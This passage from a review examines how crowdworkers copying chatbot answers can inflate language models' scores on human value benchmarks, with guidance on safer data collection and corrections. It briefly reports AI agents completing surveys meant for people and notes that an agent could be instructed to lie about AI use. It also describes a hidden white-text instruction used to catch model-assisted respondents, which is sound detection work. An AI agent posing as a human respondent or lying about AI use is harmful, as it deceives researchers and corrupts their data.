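Only the human labels had changed. For a label about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82. The substantive findings changed too. Without help, people labelled four excerpts as describing a vaccine decision based on data, compared with 19 when they had GPT-4's suggestions.

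People adopted GPT-4's suggestions even when told they came from AI. The overlap between GPT-4's labels and the majority's was 81 to 87% across the three ways of presenting the suggestions, compared with 40% without suggestions. People who saw suggestions took at least as long as the unassisted group, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. About 12% of the answers to comprehension questions were wrong, with no significant difference between groups, so such questions would not have revealed the model's influence.

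Some of the rise in agreement may come from better labels. Picking from 20 labels is tedious, and a suggestion can remind someone of a label they would have missed. Scoring each model against labels made with the other model's suggestions would help separate this from copying, because better labels should raise both models' scores.

The rise of more than .30 in this experiment is much larger than one would expect from covert use in an ordinary dataset. Everyone in the assisted groups saw suggestions, whereas perhaps 1% of submissions on Prolific involve a chatbot. All five people who labelled an excerpt also saw the same list, the exact one that the researchers later scored. Workers who consult chatbots on their own use different models and prompts. However, someone who seeks out a chatbot's answer is probably more likely to adopt it than someone who sees an unrequested suggestion. The unassisted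 group may also have included a few covert users, which would make the measured rise slightly too small.

The task was to recognise themes in a text, not to judge right and wrong. People may hold their moral opinions more firmly than their views about which label fits.

### Which value datasets could be affected

The date of collection matters most, because hardly anyone could have copied from a chatbot before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

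Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 American polls that Pew conducted between April 2017 and July 2021, so it contains practically no model-written answers. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and published it in June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Large international surveys take a long time to conduct and publish, so few of its answers are likely to be model-written. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 people in each. A few respondents copying answers from a model would barely change its results.

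*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected judgments of whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In the smaller of its two parts, 123 Americans each rated 350 conversations. At the median of two minutes per conversation, this takes almost 12 hours, which gives people a strong reason to look for shortcuts. The researchers removed 19 of these raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign would identify someone who patiently copied a chatbot's varied answers. But the paper appeared in June 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, so raters had little time to do this. The data for this part include a time stamp for every response, so anyone can check how many ratings came after the release.

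*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is more exposed to this problem. The researchers recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in November and December 2023. Participants described their values, wrote instructions for an ideal AI, talked with several language models and rated the replies on a slider. The researchers asked them not to use a model to write their own answers and warned that anyone who did would not be paid, but they did not block it technically.

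Kirk and colleagues later inspected 100 of the participants' texts and judged none to be model-written. Even so, up to 3% of all the texts could be recognisably model-written, and the total share could be higher because people often fail to recognise model text. The written descriptions of values are the easiest part to hand to a chatbot. The slider ratings are probably safer, because a participant who has just read two to four short replies gains little by asking another model which is best.

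The Moral Dilemma Dataset from Russo and colleagues is the most exposed to model-written text, judging by its date, because it consists of Reddit comments from July to December 2024. The commenters were unpaid volunteers, but nobody checked who or what wrote the comments, and Reddit users can post as many as they like.

The ten most common values accounted for 81.6% of all mentions in the models' reasons but only 35.2% in the commenters' reasons. Models therefore did not write most of the comments, but they could have written a smaller share. If 10% of the comments were model-written and had the models' narrow range of values, the figure for the genuine comments would be about 30%, and the overall figure of 35.2% would not look suspicious.

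| Dataset | When people answered | Who answered | Format | Screening | Risk of copied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 2017–2021 | Pew's American panel | Multiple choice | Pew's quality checks and weights | Practically none |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Published June 2023 | National samples | Multiple choice | By the survey organisations | Very low |
| DICES | Published June 2023 | Recruited raters in the US and India | Yes, no or unsure | Speed and identical answers | Low, and partly checkable |
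| PRISM | November–December 2023 | Prolific | Sliders and free text | Request, warning and 100 texts inspected | Moderate for text, lower for ratings |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | July–December 2024 | Unpaid Reddit users | Verdict with a reason | None for model use | Unknown |
| Moral scenarios of Schröder and colleagues | Published 2025 | Prolific | Ratings from −4 to +4 | One attention check | Probably low |

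These are judgments about opportunity, not measurements.

### Other reasons for high agreement

Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of .95 between a model's ratings and human ratings from before ChatGPT, so copying cannot explain that agreement. A high score on a recent dataset therefore does not prove that workers copied their answers from a model.

A model's training text may already contain the answers, whether in the benchmark itself, the surveys behind it or papers that discuss the results. *It Knew Too Much* tested language models on a question about trust from the World Values Survey. Their answers correlated strongly with the known results across language communities, but the models also referred to those results explicitly and unprompted. Small changes to the task could strengthen the correlation or practically eliminate it.

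Russo and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by rewording the dilemmas and using posts from after the GPT models' training period. They also asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each reworded post came from the original forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised. These steps make memorised verdicts unlikely, though a model trained on millions of older comments from the same forum will still have learned the forum's habits.

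Researchers usually test for memorised answers by using new items. When Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in the items, the correlation between model and human answers fell sharply. One would expect this drop if models rely on familiar text, but not if workers had copied their answers from models.

Someone who has discussed abortion or animal welfare with a chatbot for months may come to share its opinions. Their survey answers are then sincere and do not count towards the contamination rate, but they still make the model look more human, because the person's views have moved towards the model's.

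*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) ran a simulation on real social networks in which AI altered the opinions that some users expressed. The average opinion on abortion shifted as the share of AI users grew. The size of the shift depends on the simulation's assumptions, so the result shows that the effect is possible but not how much of it has happened. *Synthetic social data* (2025) adds that people who believe an AI is neutral may be influenced by its biases.

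**Models and people really are similar.** *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how language models, human coders and crowdworkers labelled texts. Agreement between models and coders closely followed agreement among the coders themselves. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less than the models did, but should have agreed about as well if they had been copying a good model. The crowdworker comparison covered only 20 texts.

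*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that leading models agreed closely with people's majority verdict on ethical questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about .85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but that models and people chose different moral grounds for their verdicts. This difference is evidence against workers having copied whole answers from models, which would have made the grounds more similar too, but workers could still have copied only the verdicts.

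Hullman and colleagues cite a similar warning, based on 156 psychology and management experiments. Language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A benchmark that includes only well-established findings would miss these extra significant results.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels could be more closely related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. This result alone could mean that GPT-4 predicted people well or that some of them had used it. But when the researchers controlled for a second set of GPT-4 answers, the human labels were more closely related to each other than to the model's, which would not happen if people had only copied GPT-4.

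The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Old answers, familiar items | New answers, new items, unsupervised | New answers, new items, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers copy | Not inflated | Inflated | Not inflated |
| The model has seen the answers | Inflated | Not inflated | Not inflated |
| People have adopted the model's views | Not raised | Raised | Raised |
| Real similarity | High | High | High |

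More than one explanation can apply to the same dataset. Comparing the last two columns isolates copying, because supervision should not change what a model has memorized or what people sincerely believe.

### How to measure the inflation

No published study appears to have measured how much covert copying inflates models' scores on a value benchmark. *Synthetic social data* raises the concern but does not measure the effect. Zhang, Pang and colleagues simulated copying by up to 20% of workers to test their detection method, not to see how the models' scores changed.

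A suitable experiment would use newly written moral items and a single pool of crowdworkers. Researchers would randomly assign some workers to answer under supervision, without access to another device, and the rest to answer online as usual, then score the same models against both groups. If the models agree more with the unsupervised group, a possible reason is that some of those workers copied answers from a language model.

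But supervision may also make people read more carefully or give more respectable answers. The researchers could therefore test a widely used chatbot alongside models that few workers use. More careful reading should affect all the scores in much the same way, while copying should raise the popular chatbot's score most. A third group, told to use a chatbot for every answer, would show how people prompt it and how much the score rises when everyone copies.

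The size of such an experiment depends on how common copying is. Suppose that on each of 50 items 70% of people call an act wrong and the model always does, and that people who copy do so on every item. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 170 people in each group if 9% copy. If only 1% copy, the distance changes by 0.003, and they need about 8,000 in each group. Real samples would have to be larger, because honest people also differ in how strict they are. The experiment is therefore practical only where copying is common enough to affect the results noticeably.

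Chat histories like those that Sehgal and colleagues collected offer a cheaper way to study low rates. If the people who ran a value survey also supplied workers' submitted answers, researchers could identify the copied ones, remove them and recalculate the agreement score. The change in the score would directly measure inflation from ChatGPT, at least among workers willing to share their histories.

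## Collecting human value data that can be trusted

The easiest way to keep copied answers out of a dataset is to ask people not to copy. In July 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested how well this works by having 720 Prolific workers summarise a medical abstract, the same task as in their earlier studies.

### Requests and obstacles

Workers read either no request about AI, an indirect request to use their own words, or a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or similar tools, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. The page also either let them copy text as usual, showed the abstract as an image, or blocked copying and pasting. Each of the nine combinations had about 80 workers. A classifier trained to recognise model-written summaries estimated these rates of model use:

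| | Copying possible | Abstract as an image | Copying and pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated use by a little over 40%. On average across the table, the direct request lowered it by about 6 percentage points and each obstacle by 7 or 8. The indirect request lowered it by only 2 points, which could be due to chance.

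Workers' own reports are a misleading measure of how well the direct request worked. On its own, the request reduced the share who admitted using a model from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%, so the request seems to have reduced admissions more than actual use.

The obstacles may have worked by removing the time saved by using a model. Across the experiment, workers who admitted using a model finished about 22% faster than the others, but the saving was not significant where there was an obstacle. The image probably deters fewer people now, because current models can read a screenshot (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*).

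Directly asking workers not to use a model lowered the share of the abstract's key terms that their summaries kept by 5.8%. Summaries that the classifier attributed to a model kept 40.1% of these terms, compared with 31.2% for the others. Veselovsky and colleagues suspect that the request made workers wary of copying phrases from the abstract. That would matter to someone buying summaries, but a researcher who studies values cares more about variety. The model-written summaries resembled each other much more than the human ones did, but the requests and obstacles did not make the summaries measurably more varied overall, perhaps because most workers had not used a model to begin with.

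Blocking paste can also make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used a model, far fewer than the 83.7% they had flagged without the block. But 29% of the responses in that survey were useless, perhaps because some workers who would have pasted a chatbot's answer typed a careless one instead. The block also removes the evidence that Xu and Malkin's rules depend on, so they advise allowing paste and recording it.

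They also asked 50 people on Prolific to agree to answer without AI. Their rules flagged none of them, compared with four of 50 who had seen no request, a difference that could easily be chance. WULab's *How to Detect and Safeguard Against AI in Online Surveys*, a guide for researchers at a Vienna university, repeats Prolific's claim that reminders can cut AI-assisted answers by more than 60%. The direct request in the 2023 experiment cut AI use by about 24% on average.

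The same request had a clearer effect on AI agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three commercial agents 30 times each on the ordinary survey and 30 times each on the version with the request. Claude completed 17 ordinary surveys but none with the request. Perplexity completed 21 ordinary surveys and seven with the request, and in all seven it selected the option saying that it could not guarantee to avoid AI. Gemini refused every time. A final question about AI use also identified nearly all the completed runs. Someone could instruct an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently, but both questions take almost no effort to add.

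A paste block offers little protection in a survey that collects only ratings, because participants have nothing to paste. The request and the final question still apply.

### Choosing where the answers come from

Researchers can also reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask and under what conditions. Each option leaves something open:

| Option | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | What it leaves open |
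|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted worker list | Repeated carelessness and fraud | Some honest people end up blocked | Accounts that change hands, careful workers who copy |
| Identity check | Duplicate and foreign accounts | Less privacy | Rented accounts, chatbot use by the real owner |
| Platform bot check | AI agents it can recognise | False flags | Agents it misses, chatbot help |
| Supervised session | Most outside help | Staff time, small samples | More guarded answers |
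| Recruitment by postal address | People who seek out surveys for money | Money and time | Chatbot use at home |
| Answers from before ChatGPT | Copying from chatbots | No new questions | Carelessness, older fraud, outdated opinions |

Approval rates were meant to vet workers, but researchers rarely reject submissions. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* reports that 49% of the researchers using CloudResearch had never rejected one. *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* reports that by 2024, MTurk workers with an approval rate of at least 95% gave practically no better data than workers recruited without any requirement.

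CloudResearch built its list from researchers' exclusion lists, workers' answers to its own test questions, and technical signs of fraud, such as several attempts from one device. Researchers can privately exclude workers they do not want again without rejecting their work, and the company looks for workers who appear on many of these lists.

David Hauser and his co-authors, most of them at CloudResearch, tested the result on about 300 approved workers, 300 blocked workers and 300 who met the standard MTurk filters. The survey included the question Oppenheimer and colleagues had used about the price of a soda on the beach.

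| | Approved | Standard filters | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions correct, of 6 | 5.25 | 4.61 | 3.57 |
| Attention checks passed, of 4 | 3.87 | 3.42 | 3.02 |
| Offered more than $20 for the soda | 3.0% | 18.8% | 35.8% |

In the soda experiment, one person offered $780,000. Approved workers offered more when the seller was a resort, as in earlier research, but the seller made no significant difference to what blocked workers offered. The attention checks are partly circular as a test, because CloudResearch had used similar questions to compile the list. This objection applies less to the soda experiment. The study appeared in November 2022, so it is evidence about carelessness and fraud, not chatbots.

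Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signals across studies to find the few workers who account for most chatbot use, which a single researcher cannot do. Suppose a check flags half of all AI-assisted submissions and 1% of the others. A worker who uses a chatbot on 5.5% of submissions, about the rate among the heaviest users in their data, will have 3.7% of submissions flagged. A worker who uses one on 0.4% will have 1.2% flagged. After 20 submissions, most workers of either kind will have one flag or none. After 500, the heavy user will have about 18 flags and the lighter user about six.

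An exclusion list like this can still affect whose values a survey records. If researchers exclude people for failing attention checks, for example, younger and less educated people will probably end up on more lists.

**Identity checks and refunds.** Prolific backs its identity and bot checks with a double-credit guarantee for qualifying studies published since 31 March 2026. The guarantee does not cover AI agents that a researcher detects by any means other than Prolific's own bot check, or answers that a person took from a chatbot.

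Researchers could exclude the flagged submissions without the credit, so it does not make the remaining data cleaner. Prolific also advises against using the check in studies that require assistive technology, because it may falsely flag participants. A survey of the general public that automatically drops everyone flagged could therefore lose some disabled people's answers.

**Supervised sessions.** Rilla and colleagues describe live video sessions, in which participants answer aloud, as the highest level of verification. These sessions also take far more staff time. Two hundred 20-minute interviews take about 67 hours, not counting scheduling.

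Whether that is worthwhile depends on the contamination rate. Suppose half of people call an act wrong and a chatbot always does. If 1% of an online sample copy the chatbot, the recorded share rises by half a percentage point. A supervised sample of 200 avoids this error, but its standard error is 3.5 points, compared with 1.1 points for an online sample of 2,000. The supervised sample gives the more accurate estimate only if more than about 7% of the online participants copy the chatbot. For ratings collected on Prolific, the larger online sample is probably better, with a small supervised sample as a check for serious problems.

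WULab's guide cites a comparison by Celebi and colleagues in which data from Prolific seemed similar in quality to data from a laboratory. The guide also recommends that researchers first test people's answers in a short survey, then invite those who did well to the main study.

Panels like Pew Research Center's recruit by mailing invitations to home addresses, so nobody can join just by finding a link or opening several accounts. But people still answer on their own devices and can consult a chatbot. Recruiting by mail also costs more and takes longer than posting a study on a crowdwork platform.

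Survey answers collected before ChatGPT's release cannot have come from it, but they become less useful as people change. Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that even spoken language has shifted since the release. Older surveys also lack questions about newer moral problems, and their results may be in a model's training data. Researchers can still repeat some old questions in a new survey and compare the answers. If the new answers are closer to those of popular chatbots, that is a reason to look for copying, although people may sincerely have changed their minds.

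Combining measures helps because they flag different people. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* describes a study in which 16 participants followed an instruction hidden in white text, but only two of them scored low on Google's automatic test for bots. A few other participants passed every check but submitted identical nonsense. *Safeguarding Online Research in Eating Disorders Against Fraud* also recommends several layers of protection, but warns that they place a considerable burden on both participants and researchers. For a two-minute survey, a long series of checks could take more effort than the questions.

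### What researchers do now

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* reports a survey of current practice among 155 researchers, conducted between August 2025 and March 2026. Most work in engineering sciences, a category that includes computational linguistics, and more than half are in Europe. One hundred had used crowdsourcing to collect free-text answers, and 44 of those researchers had seen answers they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years' experience, the share was 60%. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, so these shares may be too high for the field as a whole. But some researchers may have missed model-written answers or never looked for them.

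Of the 44, 41 had expected some model use and 31 had taken precautions:

- 21 warned workers about using language models.
- 19 included attention checks, although language models pass most ordinary ones.
- 10 blocked copying and pasting.
- 6 used a CAPTCHA.

Of the ten researchers who expected the problem but did nothing, five were unsure what to do. Afterwards, many researchers treated a fast completion time as a sign of model use, but the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using models were, if anything, slower than the others.

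Most researchers excluded, labelled or set aside the suspect answers, but 13.6% kept at least some without any special treatment. Seventeen of the 44 had rejected submissions, and the same number had blocked workers. These rejections are compatible with the 99.6% approval rate that Sehgal and colleagues observed for AI-assisted submissions, because a researcher who rejects one obvious case may approve many others without noticing them.

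These habits make published datasets hard to compare. Two teams could start with the same answers, exclude different people and report different human averages, with neither explaining whom it excluded.

### Reporting a score when some copying remains

*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin's 2026 review, counts spillover as a form of contamination, alongside full delegation to an agent and partial use of a model. Spillover means people answer differently because they expect AI to be involved, even if nobody uses it. For example, participants might avoid careful phrasing in case it sounds like a chatbot. Rilla and colleagues warn that stricter controls can increase spillover.

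The review also recommends choosing a collection method based on how the data will be used as evidence. For instance, a researcher could test the wording of new moral scenarios on an ordinary online sample but use a stricter method to collect the human reference data.

For data that may still contain copied answers, the review calls for sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating a result under different assumptions about contamination. With total variation distance, this is simple if workers copied the model under test:

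true distance = measured distance / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the contamination rate. Suppose 1,000 people on Prolific rate 50 acts and explain each rating in writing. The average distance between their ratings and model A's is 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.25.

The researcher needs a plausible range for λ. Sehgal and colleagues' figure of 1% is a reasonable low value. Studies with open questions have found apparent model use of 8 or 9% on Prolific, so 9% can serve as the high value, on the cautious assumption that everyone who copied an explanation from a model also copied the rating. The 33% from the 2023 summarising studies is an extreme case.

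| Assumed λ | Corrected distance | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.240 | 0.760 |
| 1% | 0.242 | 0.758 |
| 9% | 0.264 | 0.736 |
| 33% | 0.358 | 0.642 |

The researcher should also correct both ends of the confidence interval. If 1% of the ratings came from the model, the interval becomes 0.232 to 0.253, and if 9% did, it becomes 0.253 to 0.275. The researcher should therefore report a distance of 0.23 to 0.28 and state the assumption that between 1% and 9% of the ratings came from the model.

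It also helps to calculate how much copying would overturn a conclusion. A claim that model A is within 0.25 of people fails once λ exceeds 4%, since 0.24 / 0.96 = 0.25. The claim therefore holds at the Prolific average but fails at the rate for open questions.

Comparisons between models can be more robust. Suppose models A and B have measured distances from people of 0.24 and 0.26, and differ from each other by 0.10. If a share λ of the responses were copied from A, the true distance between B and people is at least (0.26 − 0.10λ) / (1 − λ). This is greater than A's corrected distance, 0.24 / (1 − λ), until λ reaches 20%, and the same limit applies if workers copied B. Model A therefore remains closer to people at any plausible rate of copying for this survey, unless many workers used some third model.

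Removing flagged answers partly tests these assumptions. If λ is 9% and a detector removes 60% of the copied answers and 1% of the honest ones, copied answers make up 3.8% of the remaining data, and the distance should rise from 0.24 to about 0.254. If the distance barely changes, the flagged people may have chosen their own ratings, or the detector may have flagged the wrong people. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* also recommends comparing results before and after filtering.

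Dividing by 1 − λ does not correct for careless answers or spillover. It also does not work for correlations, which require solving the longer formula for the true value.

Lin proposes a minimum reporting checklist for online studies in vulnerable settings. For a value benchmark, the following details would let readers redo the calculation:

- the platform, the entry filters and the dates on which people answered
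- the exact wording of any request about AI, including which kinds of help it allowed
- each check, its cut-off and the number of people it flagged
- the score before and after exclusions
- the assumed range for λ, the reasons for it and the score at both ends.

Publishing all the checks also helps cheats evade them, and the review calls for rules that balance openness against this risk. As a compromise, researchers could keep the checks private during data collection and publish them afterwards, but they would then need new ones for the next study.

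### When people form opinions with a chatbot

Lin ends by asking when AI help is contamination and when it is part of how people now think. The answer depends on whether a study is about the judgments people make unaided or those they make with their usual tools.

There is a good case for counting a chatbot's help as contamination in a value benchmark. If a chatbot supplied the verdict, the benchmark partly compares the model with itself, even if the person sincerely agrees. Veselovsky and colleagues also worry that unusual opinions will be lost, because model-written answers are more uniform. One researcher quoted in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* argued that "there is no reason to crowdsource in the first place" if a model's output is good enough.

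On the other hand, people have always formed moral opinions with help from friends, books and clergy, and researchers don't exclude respondents for this. Someone who usually talks through difficult decisions with a chatbot may give a less realistic answer when a survey forbids it. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating model use with cheating, and ask whether text corrected by a spellchecker counts as synthetic. Researchers disagree about model use in crowdsourcing. Of 120 who gave an opinion, 14 said it was never acceptable, while 61 could accept it for some purposes, such as correcting grammar.

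The comparison of chatbots with friends and books is most convincing for opinions that people already held when they started the survey. It is much weaker for an answer that someone got from a chatbot to finish a paid task and may have forgotten an hour later. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking the same question again a week later, under supervision. People who had adopted the chatbot's view should mostly repeat it, while those who had only copied it would have to give their own.

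Researchers studying unaided judgment should ask participants not to use AI and, where copying is common, supervise at least some of them. If the aim is to learn how people decide in everyday life, researchers should let participants use a chatbot and record which one they used and its responses. To study both, they can have participants answer alone, consult a chatbot and then answer again.

Suppose 60% of people call an act wrong at first and 72% call it wrong after consulting a chatbot, while the model being tested calls it wrong 90% of the time. The distance between the model and people falls from 0.30 to 0.18. Both figures are correct, but a developer who published only the second would credit the model with agreement that a chatbot helped create.

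This design cannot remove the influence of conversations people had with chatbots before the study. Researchers can ask how often participants discuss moral questions with chatbots and report the agreement score separately for frequent and infrequent users. A higher score among frequent users would be consistent with influence, but it could also occur because people who already agreed with chatbots enjoy talking to them more.
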